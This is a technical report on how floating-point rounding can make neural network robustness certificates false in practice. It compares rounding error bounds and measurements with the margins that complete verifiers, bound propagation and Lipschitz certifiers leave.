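# How much floating-point rounding matters for neural network certificates in practice

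## What does a certificate promise, and where does rounding enter?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input can change the prediction even when a person sees no difference between the two images. Researchers call these changed inputs adversarial examples. A defence can be tested by attacking it, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that several defences looked successful when published and then failed against a new class of attack. A robustness certificate is a claim, based on a computation, that the network predicts the same class for every input within a stated distance of a given one. If the claim is true, no attack, including a new one, can find an adversarial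 example within that distance.

Most proofs behind certificates treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Deployed networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. A certificate can therefore be true of the mathematical function but false of the deployed program. How much this matters depends on the size of the rounding errors relative to the certificate's margin, and on who picks the input, the network and the hardware.

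### The claim and its margin form

Write N(x) for the list of scores at input x. A certificate at x with radius ε claims:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring distance, and two norms cover nearly all the evidence. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so ε = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 lets every pixel move by a tenth of the range at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and there the pixels share one budget. Radii in different norms are not comparable. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, an image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 takes in images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

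A robustness certificate can hold even when the predicted class is wrong. For example, a network that gives every input the same class is robust everywhere but useless. Papers therefore often report verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies.

Certifiers work with an equivalent form of the claim. Let i be the predicted class at x and j a competing class. The margin at x′ is

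m_j(x′) = N(x′)_i − N(x′)_j

and, ties aside, the class stays the same over the whole ball of radius ε exactly when the margin against every competing class stays positive over it. With ten classes that makes nine margins. The job of a certifier (or verifier; the two words mean the same here) is to show that the smallest value each margin takes in the ball is above zero.

A certifier is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it certifies every input that is in fact robust. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that never issues a certificate is sound and one that always issues them is complete. Soundness also depends on which network the certificate describes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns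 the network as it runs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines soundness and completeness for a radius around an input. A radius is sound if no input within it changes the class, and complete if every larger radius contains an input that does. The paper also discusses randomised smoothing, which is outside the scope of this report because its certificates hold only with high probability.

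### Three kinds of certifier

Complete verifiers look for the exact answer. MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' tool, turns the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It handles networks built from linear steps and ReLUs, which compute y = max(x, 0). If a ReLU's input has known bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, the function can be written exactly as four inequalities using an extra variable a that is either 0 or 1: y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver then looks for an adversarial example, a point in the ball at which some other class scores higher, and the input is certified if no such point exists. For one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified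 all the rest. However, the underlying problem is NP-complete, so complete verifiers can take a long time to run, and under a time limit they also leave some inputs unresolved.

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each activation function between two straight lines and carries these bounds back through the layers to the input. This produces a linear function of the input that lies below the true score everywhere in the ball and whose minimum is easy to compute. For a lower bound w·x′ + c on a margin over an ℓ∞ ball, the minimum is w·x + c − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). If the minimum is positive, the certificate follows.

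DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), works in a similar way. In the paper's overview example, two pixels range over [−1, 1], so a neuron that adds them has an input x between −2 and 2. DeepPoly bounds the neuron's ReLU output above by the line 0.5x + 1, which allows an output of 1 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Such losses of precision add up from layer to layer, which is why an incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust inputs. DeepPoly bounds the two final scores by the intervals [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't show which score is higher. But it also keeps the formulas for the scores, x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₀. Their difference is x₉ + 1, which is at least 1 because x₉ is the output of a ReLU.

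Lipschitz certificates need the least work per input. A Lipschitz constant L for a margin bounds how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input, so within distance ε of x the margin can fall by at most L·ε. The certifier checks, for each competing class, whether

m_j(x) > L_j · ε

and issues the certificate if every check passes. With a margin of 2 and L = 5, any radius below 0.4 passes. An early version, from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, starts from a constant for the whole list of scores and gives a radius of margin/(√2·L); the √2 is there because one score can fall while another rises. To get L, a program usually bounds how far each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector (the matrix's spectral norm) and multiplies the results, since a ReLU never moves two points further apart. This is pessimistic, as it supposes that the worst stretch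 in every layer happens along the same path. On the other hand the program computes L once per network, and afterwards each input takes milliseconds, according to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

### Floating point

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format, float32, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. The significand of a normal number always begins with 1, which isn't stored, so the format has 24 significant bits. The gap between neighbouring numbers is 2⁻²³ between 1 and 2 and doubles at every higher power of two, so between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ float32 can represent only every second whole number.

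When the exact result of an operation falls into a gap, the hardware normally returns the nearest representable number. For a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division this gives

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

where u, the unit roundoff, depends only on the format. The rule fails if the result is too large for the format (overflow), and results extremely close to zero need a tiny absolute error term as well.

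| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | u in decimal | Smallest positive whole number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | about 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,049 |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Float32 cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, which lies exactly halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. The tie-breaking rule picks the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, so the sum 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The relative error is negligible, about 6 parts in 100 million, but subtracting 2²⁴ from the result then gives 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues use this example to show that precision matters, since float64 gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in float32.

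Both effects affect certificates. A margin is a difference between two scores, so an error that is small relative to the scores can be large relative to the margin. Each neuron also adds up many products in an order that depends on the library and hardware, so two machines with the same weights and input can return slightly different scores. Error bounds for whole networks build on the one-operation rule above, but deriving them takes more than multiplying by u.

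### Two places where rounding enters

Rounding enters when the machine runs the network. The certificate concerns the real-arithmetic scores N(x′), but the machine computes rounded scores. If the true margin at some x′ is positive but smaller than the rounding error there, the machine may report another class. Rounding affects a Lipschitz certificate at both x and x′, because the certifier computes the margin at x from rounded scores and then draws a conclusion about rounded scores at x′. A larger L does not fix this. As Murray notes, the floating-point execution of a network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

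Rounding also enters when the certifier computes its bound or radius. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, whose exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. A program that evaluates this formula rounds at each step, and Jin and colleagues distinguish the exact radius from the computed one. If the computed radius is larger than the exact one, an adversarial example can lie between the two. MIPVerify has the same problem because it uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in float64, as Jia and Rinard (2020) describe in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

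A certifier's own rounding can make its check meaningless. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows this with a toy network that nobody would deploy. The network has one input x and two scores, t·x and −t·x, where t is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal float32 number. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, but an earlier Lipschitz certifier, working in floating point, computed the constant as 0. It therefore certified every output at every radius, even though the predicted class changes at x = 0.

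Removing rounding errors from the certifier does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues eliminated the certifier's rounding by writing it in exact rational arithmetic, and they proved the code correct with a program verifier. Their specification still describes the network in real arithmetic, which they list as a limitation. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up has the same limitation when the bounds are meant to enclose only the exact real-arithmetic score, because a machine that adds in a different order may produce rounded scores outside them. Singh and colleagues present DeepPoly as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues agree that it is sound for the real-arithmetic network but dispute that it is sound for the deployed one. Accounting for the network's rounding, in turn, does not correct errors in the certifier. Suppose a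 Lipschitz check adds a correct allowance for the network's rounding to L·ε, but a faulty computation gives L = 0. Any input whose margin exceeds the allowance then passes at every radius.

### False certificates, and who chooses what

A certificate is false if the network, as it actually runs, classifies some input within the certified radius differently from the original input. The network must be able to receive that input, so its coordinates must be representable in the network's number format. Ordinary images are more restricted, since their pixels usually take only 256 values. Computing the norm that measures the distance between the two inputs also involves rounding, so a point just outside the radius can appear to lie inside it. Jin and colleagues therefore report attacks both with the norm as ordinary software computes it and with a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm.

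Programming errors can also cause false certificates. Tobler and colleagues found two in the same earlier certifier, one of which certified any output whose scores were all equal. These errors are evidence about software quality and should not count towards the size of the rounding problem.

How alarming a false certificate is depends on how it came about. In the most ordinary case, no adversary is involved. A team trains a network, certifies its test inputs and runs it on the intended machine. A false certificate can then arise only if the rounding errors happen to exceed both the amount by which the input passed the test and the conservatism of the certifier's bound.

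An attacker who cannot change an honestly trained network can still choose its input. By querying the certifier, the attacker can search for inputs that only just pass instead of relying on chance. For these inputs, a very small rounding error is enough to make the certificate wrong. Jia and Rinard study this case by adjusting the brightness of images until the verifier's answer is about to flip. Jin and colleagues attack the computed radius around unaltered inputs.

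An attacker who controls the network can do more. Jia and Rinard argue that this case is realistic because an organisation may use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. The supplier can then choose weights that make rounding errors large, or that make the verifier's arithmetic give wrong results, while accuracy on ordinary data stays normal.

The execution environment can also change after certification. It includes the hardware, the library, the number format and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues also count the number of inputs processed together, since this can alter the order of additions. On parallel hardware, the order may differ from one run to the next. A change of environment can be innocent, such as a move from a CPU to a GPU, but a malicious supplier can also design the weights so that the network behaves well in the verifier's environment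 and switching to the customer's triggers bad behavior.

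## How large are the rounding errors?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of dot products. Each neuron multiplies its n inputs by n weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the total. The rounding error in one such sum has a simple bound, but it is harder to determine how that error affects the scores after passing through the remaining layers. The rounding deviation is the difference between a network's floating-point output and its output in exact arithmetic.

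### One dot product

Let the exact result be s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and suppose the machine computes the products and adds them from left to right. By the one-operation rule, each multiplication and each addition brings in a factor (1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ u. The product w₁x₁ goes through one multiplication and n − 1 additions, so it picks up n such factors, and later products pick up fewer. No product therefore changes by a relative amount of more than (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, and

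|computed s − exact s| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

The bound holds for any order of additions, because each product goes through at most n − 1 of them. When nu is small, the first factor is very close to nu. Numerical analysts often use the slightly larger nu/(1 − nu) instead, as Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) do in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*.

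A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network has n = 784. In float32, nu is 784 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the three formulas agree to four digits. In float16 they differ noticeably, with nu equal to 0.38, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 to 0.47 and nu/(1 − nu) to 0.62. The 47% bound is still valid but of little use.

The bound is relative to the sum of the absolute products, which can be much larger than s itself when positive and negative products cancel. The ratio of that sum to |s| is the condition number of the dot product, which is central to the analysis in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* by El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025). Suppose the absolute products add up to 3 and s is 0.03. The condition number is then 100, and the relative error in s can reach 100 × 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about half a percent. The absolute error can reach 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ whatever the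 value of s. The absolute error matters more for a certificate because it is compared with a margin. The figure of 3 comes from a three-layer MNIST network, in which El arar and colleagues found that the sum of absolute products varies far less from neuron to neuron than the dot product does. They approximated the condition numbers reasonably well by replacing the sum with the constant 3.

### The typical error

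The error reaches the bound only if all 784 roundings are as large as the format allows and have the same sign. Most rounding errors are smaller than u, and their signs vary. If they behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of n. For n = 784, the typical float32 error is then about √784 × 2⁻²⁴ = 28 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of absolute products, or 1/28 of the worst case.

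Under the random model, the relative change to a product stays below about λ√n·u with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), for any positive λ. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ = 1 in their experiments. The formula then gives a negative probability, which guarantees nothing, so √n·u is only an estimate of size. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses λ = 4, which gives a probability of 99.93% and a bound of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ for 784 terms. A whole network needs a larger λ because the bound has to hold for every weight at once. For the fully connected network that Beuzeville and colleagues trained, which has 897,000 weights, their formula gives a probability above 99.9% at λ = 6.6. The bound for 784 terms is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, still only about a quarter of the worst case.

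All of this depends on the random model. The model holds for stochastic rounding, in which the hardware rounds up or down by chance, but ordinary rounding is deterministic and sometimes errs repeatedly in the same direction. For example, adding 4,096 ones one at a time in float16 gives 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. That is half the correct sum, while √n·u predicts an error of about 3%.

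Rounding errors in trained networks tend to be smaller than √n·u. The error in each addition is proportional to the running total at that point. If the weights scatter around zero, so do the products, and the running total stays small compared with the sum of absolute products. For mean-zero weights and random rounding errors, Beuzeville and colleagues derive a bound of about c·u, where c is near 2.5 regardless of the sum's length. In float32, this bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

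Fast libraries also lower the worst case as a side effect, because they rarely add 784 products in a row. If a program splits the products into 28 blocks of 28, sums each block and then adds the 28 subtotals, each product comes from one multiplication and goes through at most 54 additions. The worst case falls from 784u to 55u, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. Beuzeville and colleagues wrote their matrix products as plain loops so that the code would match the theory, and they expect their bounds to be more pessimistic for blocked code.

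### From layer to layer

The next layer receives inputs that already contain errors and adds its own. El arar and colleagues give a recurrence for this. For a ReLU network, whose activation function involves no rounding, it simplifies to

error after layer ℓ ≈ κ × (nu + error after layer ℓ − 1)

where the errors are the largest relative errors in each layer and κ is the layer's largest condition number. An error made in an early layer thus gets multiplied by the condition numbers of all the layers after it. Take three layers of 784 inputs each in float32, and suppose κ = 100 in every one. The bound is 0.5% after the first layer, 47% after the second and about 4,700% after the third, at which point it carries no information.

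Real networks don't behave like this, mainly because the signs of the errors rarely match the signs of the weights. Suppose a layer has 784 inputs, each off by the same amount e, and weights with mean zero and standard deviation 1/28. (Beuzeville and colleagues use this 1/√n scale for their random networks because trained layers often end up close to it.) The absolute values of the weights add up to about 22. If every input error has the same sign as its weight, the output is off by 22e. If the signs are unrelated, the contributions add up like a random walk, and the output is typically off by √784 × e/28, which is e. Three such layers multiply the worst-case error by about 11,000 but leave the typical error roughly unchanged. To guarantee anything about the deployed network, a certifier has to carry some version of the worst case through every layer.

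ReLUs reduce the error further, because a neuron whose input is clearly negative outputs exactly 0 with or without rounding and so passes on no error. In the MNIST networks of El arar and colleagues, 77% to 84% of the ReLU inputs were negative. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, 80% to 90% were negative.

Beuzeville and colleagues avoid the compounding by looking for a slightly different network that would produce the computed output in exact arithmetic. Each of its weights differs from the original by a relative amount of at most about nu, plus a term for the activation function that vanishes for ReLU. This difference is called the backward error. In float32, rounding in a layer with 784 inputs has no more effect than changing each of its weights by 5 parts in 100,000. To get the error in the scores, one must still multiply the backward error by the condition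 number of the whole network, which measures how strongly the output reacts to such changes.

### Measured errors

To test their bounds, Beuzeville and colleagues trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, one fully connected and one with convolutional layers. During training, they compared float32 outputs for ten test images with float64 outputs, which they treated as exact. Even the √n bounds were rather pessimistic, and the bound for mean-zero weights was much closer to the measured errors. For the fully connected network, the plotted output errors and bounds span about eight powers of ten. The convolutional network had a backward error about ten times smaller than the fully connected one but a similar relative error in its output, so its output must be about ten times more sensitive. The output errors are relative errors at whichever output is worst, which may be close to zero, so they are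 a poor guide to the error in a margin.

Jia and Rinard showed the effect of rounding in a single network. They took an MNIST image that the verifier had certified, picked the pixel with the largest influence on the output, and shifted it by up to 10⁻⁶ in either direction. No ReLU switched on or off in this range, so in exact arithmetic the scores would change in proportion to the shift. Instead, the scores fluctuated irregularly, and tiny shifts sometimes moved them by much more than neighbouring shifts did. This fluctuation must come from rounding. Jia and Rinard allowed 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the score for numerical error on the verifier's side, a value they chose from experience.

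Jia and Rinard then ran five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, on the whole MNIST test set. Even after the first layer, where each output is a single dot product, the implementations usually showed different patterns of error relative to the CPU version that uses matrix multiplication. One of the five uses Winograd's method, which saves multiplications by first combining neighbouring pixels into sums and differences. These extra steps also introduce rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard describe the method as faster but less accurate than the others.

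Comparing implementations or machines can understate the rounding deviation, which is the distance from exact arithmetic. If the outputs of two programs differ by d, at least one is off by d/2 or more. But if the outputs match, they may share an error, which is likely when both programs use the same library.

With that caveat, the widest set of measurements comes from Yao and colleagues. Their system checks whether a remote provider really ran the model that a customer paid for, so they had to measure how much results differ between honest providers' machines. They ran three large models in float32 on four types of Nvidia GPU: ResNet-152, which classifies images, and the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B. For each of the thousands of operators in a model, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, they compared the outputs element by element across GPUs on 50 inputs. The average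 differences were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Apart from isolated spikes, they did not grow with depth, even though each GPU ran the model from the beginning and later operators inherited any earlier differences. This fits errors growing by a factor near 1 per layer rather than 22. But averages don't show the largest differences, and a single bad score can make a certificate fail. The researchers had also turned off TF32, a GPU mode that keeps only 11 significant bits of each number going into a multiplication, so networks that nominally run in float32 can have larger errors.

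Yao and colleagues compared these differences with theoretical bounds for each operator. For BERT-large, 80% of operators showed average differences of at most 10⁻⁶, while the bounds were most often around 10⁻³. For Qwen3-8B, the differences lay between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and the bounds between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The bounds for these two models were thus 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences, even though they cover only the rounding inside one operator and not errors inherited from earlier ones. For ResNet-152, however, both the differences and the bounds were around 10⁻⁵, with a longer tail of large values for the bounds, so theoretical bounds don't always overstate the error a hundredfold.

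Small errors could still matter if they all shifted the output in the same direction, and Yao and colleagues tested this too. They used a gradient-based search to choose small changes at every operator that would together push a rival class above the predicted one. When they limited the changes to the differences recorded between GPUs, the search never succeeded. It moved the margin by about 0.02 (0.3%) in BERT-large, 0.3 (4%) in ResNet-152 and 0.8 (around 4%) in Qwen3-8B. When they allowed changes as large as the worst-case bounds, the search overturned 58.6% of BERT-large's predictions against the closest group of rivals, and 12.6% of Qwen3-8B's. It overturned none of ResNet-152's, though it reduced the margin by about a third.

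Actual rounding can't produce arbitrary changes at every operator, so the experiment exaggerates what rounding could do within those limits, but the search may also have missed stronger combinations. When coordinated, individual differences averaging around 10⁻⁵ moved ResNet-152's margin by 0.3, so the size of the errors alone does not determine their effect.

### Other number formats

For the same computation, the rounding deviation should be roughly proportional to u. Murray's results support this indirectly. He searched for false certificates near the decision boundaries of three trained networks and found them only at very small radii. From float16 to float32, these radii shrank by a factor of between 4,500 and 10,000, while u shrank by a factor of 8,192. From float32 to float64, the radii shrank by a factor of about 400 million, and u by about 540 million. The radii are distances between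 inputs, not errors in scores, but this pattern would be hard to explain if the errors did not also scale with u.

At low precision, error bounds can become too loose to be useful even when the networks still work. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) notes that worst-case analysis "dramatically overestimates the error" for large problems in such formats. The 8-bit format FP8-E4M3 has only 4 significant bits, so u is 1/16, and for 784 terms even √n·u is 1.75. Even so, the actual errors in this format are large enough to matter on ordinary inputs. El arar and colleagues stored the weights of several MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks in FP8 and added up the products in either FP8 or float16. Over 10,000 test images, float16 sums always gave higher accuracy, so the coarser rounding must have changed the predicted class of some unmodified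 images. For ReLU networks, the researchers could match float16's accuracy by recomputing fewer than a quarter of the dot products in float16.

In the table, entries marked "calculated" are values of √n·u and (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 for n = 784, relative to the sum of absolute products. The entries for the three large models come from Yao and colleagues and are absolute error sizes for single operators. For these models, "measured" means a difference between GPUs, and "bounded" means a theoretical limit.

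| Format | Computation | Typical error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8-E4M3 | Dot product, 784 terms | 1.75 (calculated) | Far above 1, no useful limit (calculated) |
| float16 | Dot product, 784 terms | 1.4 × 10⁻² (calculated) | 0.47 (calculated) |
| float32 | Dot product, 784 terms | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (calculated) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ (calculated) |
| float64 | Dot product, 784 terms | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ (calculated) | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ (calculated) |
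| float32 | BERT-large, one operator | At most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operators (measured) | Most often about 10⁻³ (bounded) |
| float32 | Qwen3-8B, one operator | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ (measured) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (bounded) |
| float32 | ResNet-152, one operator | About 10⁻⁵ (measured) | About 10⁻⁵, with a longer tail (bounded) |

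## How much room do certificates leave?

Since float32 rounding errors are usually small, what matters is how close to zero the margins of certified inputs come.

### The condition for a false certificate

Suppose a Lipschitz certifier passes an input x because the computed margin exceeds L·ε. Write m for the exact margin against some competing class, m̂ for the margin the machine computes, and e = m̂ − m for the rounding error in it. Let x′ be any other input in the ball. The room at x′ has two parts:

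slack: s = m̂(x) − L·ε

conservatism: c = L·ε − (m(x) − m(x′))

The slack is the amount by which x passed the test. The conservatism is the amount by which L·ε over-estimates the real fall in the margin from x to x′, and it is never negative if L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Adding the two gives s + c = e(x) + m(x′), and since m̂(x′) = m(x′) + e(x′),

m̂(x′) = s + c − (e(x) − e(x′))

The class can therefore flip at x′ only if e(x) − e(x′) ≥ s + c. Murray gives the same condition in words. For example, take a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3. The threshold L·ε is 1.5, so the slack s is 0.5. If the exact margin at x′ is 1.1, it has fallen by 0.9, so the conservatism c is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The class can then flip only if e(x) − e(x′) is at least 1.1.

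Only the difference between the two rounding errors matters, because raising both margins by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. The bad case is when rounding raises the margin at x and lowers it at x′.

Apart from the error at x, s + c is the exact margin at x′. Separating the two terms is still useful because the certifier computes s but usually not c. A program that must guarantee its certificates can rely only on the slack s, so Murray's floating-point check requires s to exceed the sum of two error bounds, one for x and one for the whole ball.

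Complete verifiers and bound propagation compute a lower bound B on the margin over the whole ball and issue the certificate if B is positive. They don't start from the computed margin at x, so the error there doesn't enter the calculation. For these methods, s = B and c = m(x′) − B, and the class flips only if rounding lowers the margin at x′ by at least s + c.

So far the certifier's own arithmetic has been exact. Suppose instead that its rounding makes B too high, or L·ε too low, by an amount b. The slack it reports then includes b, and the condition becomes

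e(x) − e(x′) + b ≥ s + c

with e(x) left out for verifiers that use B. In the toy network of Tobler and colleagues, where the program computed L as 0, b was the whole of L·ε.

### How the room differs by method

A complete verifier can compute the smallest margin in the ball exactly, up to its own rounding. At the input where that minimum occurs, c is zero, so the slack is the only room for rounding error. An ordinary image with a large smallest margin is as safe from rounding under a complete verifier as under any other. But complete verifiers also certify inputs whose smallest margin is 10⁻⁷, which looser methods reject.

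Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds the margin in each one, and splits further wherever the bound is negative. They may stop as soon as every bound is positive, since that proves the claim. The final bound can then be barely above zero even when the true margin is well above it, so s is tiny and c is large. A small error in the bound would invalidate the proof, but the certificate would still be true, so a near-zero bound from branch and bound is only weak evidence that the certificate is false.

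Bound propagation gives more conservative certificates. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact results with those of incomplete verifiers from 2017 and 2018, on networks not trained to suit those verifiers. They estimated that the incomplete verifiers could certify a network robust up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 only up to 0.05. A certificate at 0.05 would then leave another 0.05 of radius, about 50,000 times a rounding error equivalent to 10⁻⁶.

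Looser methods add room only up to a point, though. An issued certificate has positive slack, so its conservatism must be smaller than the exact margin at x′, and a method looser than that issues no certificate. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) measured how far the crudest form of bound propagation, which tracks only an interval for each neuron, falls below the smallest margin they could find by sampling. On 16 instances from an MNIST benchmark, the gap was at least 200,000 times that margin. Interval bounds therefore cannot certify any of these instances, which leaves no certificates for the conservatism to protect.

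A global Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere, including regions where the network is much more sensitive than it is near x, so it too tends to be loose. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, the real-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, and attacks found adversarial examples for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor refuted. Some of them may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, but Murray takes the gap as a sign that the bound is substantially loose for this network.

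This protection shrinks with the radius. Between x and x′ the margin can change by at most L·ε in either direction, so c is at most 2L·ε. With L = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the conservatism cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, about the size of a float32 rounding error. If x is also so close to the decision boundary that its slack is tiny, rounding error can exceed the slack and the conservatism combined. Murray's counterexamples for naturally trained float32 networks are of this kind, with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

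### How many test inputs come close to the threshold?

At a normal radius, few inputs can be at risk unless many pass with almost no slack. Published certification rates allow a rough count. For each input, let r be the largest radius at which it still passes. The share of inputs certified at ε is the share with r above ε. If A(ε) is that share, then among N test inputs

number with r between ε and ε + d = N × (A(ε) − A(ε + d)) ≈ N × slope × d

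where the slope is the rate at which A falls. Suppose the certified share falls by 10 percentage points when ε grows by 0.1. The slope is 1 per unit of ε, so a shift of 10⁻⁶ affects one input in a million, or 0.01 of 10,000 images.

Applying this to real networks requires converting rounding errors in the score into shifts in the radius. For a Lipschitz certifier, a slack of s allows an extra radius of s/L, so an error of size e shifts the radius by e/L. Murray doesn't report L for his networks, but his counterexamples give a rough estimate of e/L. At each of them, the rounding error was large enough to overcome the slack and the conservatism. If the Lipschitz bound is loose, the conservatism is most of L·ε, so the counterexample's radius is about e/L. The largest radii he found were roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64, 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 9 × 10⁻³ in float16, though his search may have missed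 larger ones.

The table uses these values as d for all three networks. The slope is an average from 100% at ε = 0, where any input with a positive margin passes, down to the share that the real-arithmetic check certified at the network's standard ℓ2 radius in float32.

| Network | ε | Certified | Average fall per 0.1 of ε | Images near the threshold, float64 | float32 | float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
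| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 1.4 points | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.003 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 6.5 points | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.013 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 38 points | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.08 | 340 |

The counts are per 10,000 images. In float32, one would expect to test over 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, or several million MNIST images, before finding one whose slack is so small that rounding errors could exceed it. Even then, the certificate would be false only if the rounding errors also overcame the conservatism somewhere in the ball. In float16, hundreds of CIFAR-10 images would pass with less slack than the possible rounding error, and only the conservatism would protect them from false certificates.

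A larger test set is more likely to include inputs close enough to the threshold for rounding to matter. Murray also certified a particle-physics classifier on 500,000 test inputs at a radius of 0.1, and 82.9% passed. The fraction that pass falls by an average of 1.7 per unit of ε, so if the same float32 shift applies, one or two of these inputs should lie within rounding distance of the threshold.

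The estimate assumes that the inputs are spread smoothly near the threshold, but certification curves have steep stretches that an average slope does not show. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports a binarised MNIST network (an extreme form of low-precision network) with a test accuracy of 97.4% and verified accuracies of 89.3%, 66.5% and 25.5% at three increasing radii. Most of the loss came at the larger radii, so the slope at a given ε can be several times the average. However, it would have to be far steeper to change the conclusion for float32. For one image in 10,000 to lie within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the threshold, the slope must be 50 per unit of ε, which is about 350 times the MNIST average and about 13 times the CIFAR-10 average. At that density, the whole test set would fit into a band of radii 0.02 wide.

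In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate each input's critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ radius within which the network provably classifies it correctly. For 11 of 12 standard MNIST networks, the values were statistically consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution is smooth, with no spikes. The distributions did not differ significantly between training and test data, which suggests that a count based on a test set should also hold for new inputs from the same source.

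This support has limits. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not fit a log-normal distribution, although a distribution can be smooth without being log-normal. The researchers also searched over a discrete set of radii, so we can't tell from their data whether inputs cluster at a scale of 10⁻⁶. It is reasonable to assume that natural images don't, but this is an extrapolation.

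Robust training could plausibly make many values of r cluster just above the training radius, because it penalises inputs that fail at that radius and penalises them less once they pass. People who use the training method Murray used usually avoid this problem by training at a slightly larger radius than they certify. His handwritten-character networks, for example, were trained at 0.4 and certified at 0.3, so any cluster just above 0.4 would be 0.1 away from the certification threshold, or 50,000 times the float32 shift. The particle-physics classifier was trained and certified at the same radius, 0.1, so any cluster would be just above the certification threshold, and the estimate of one or two inputs could be too low.

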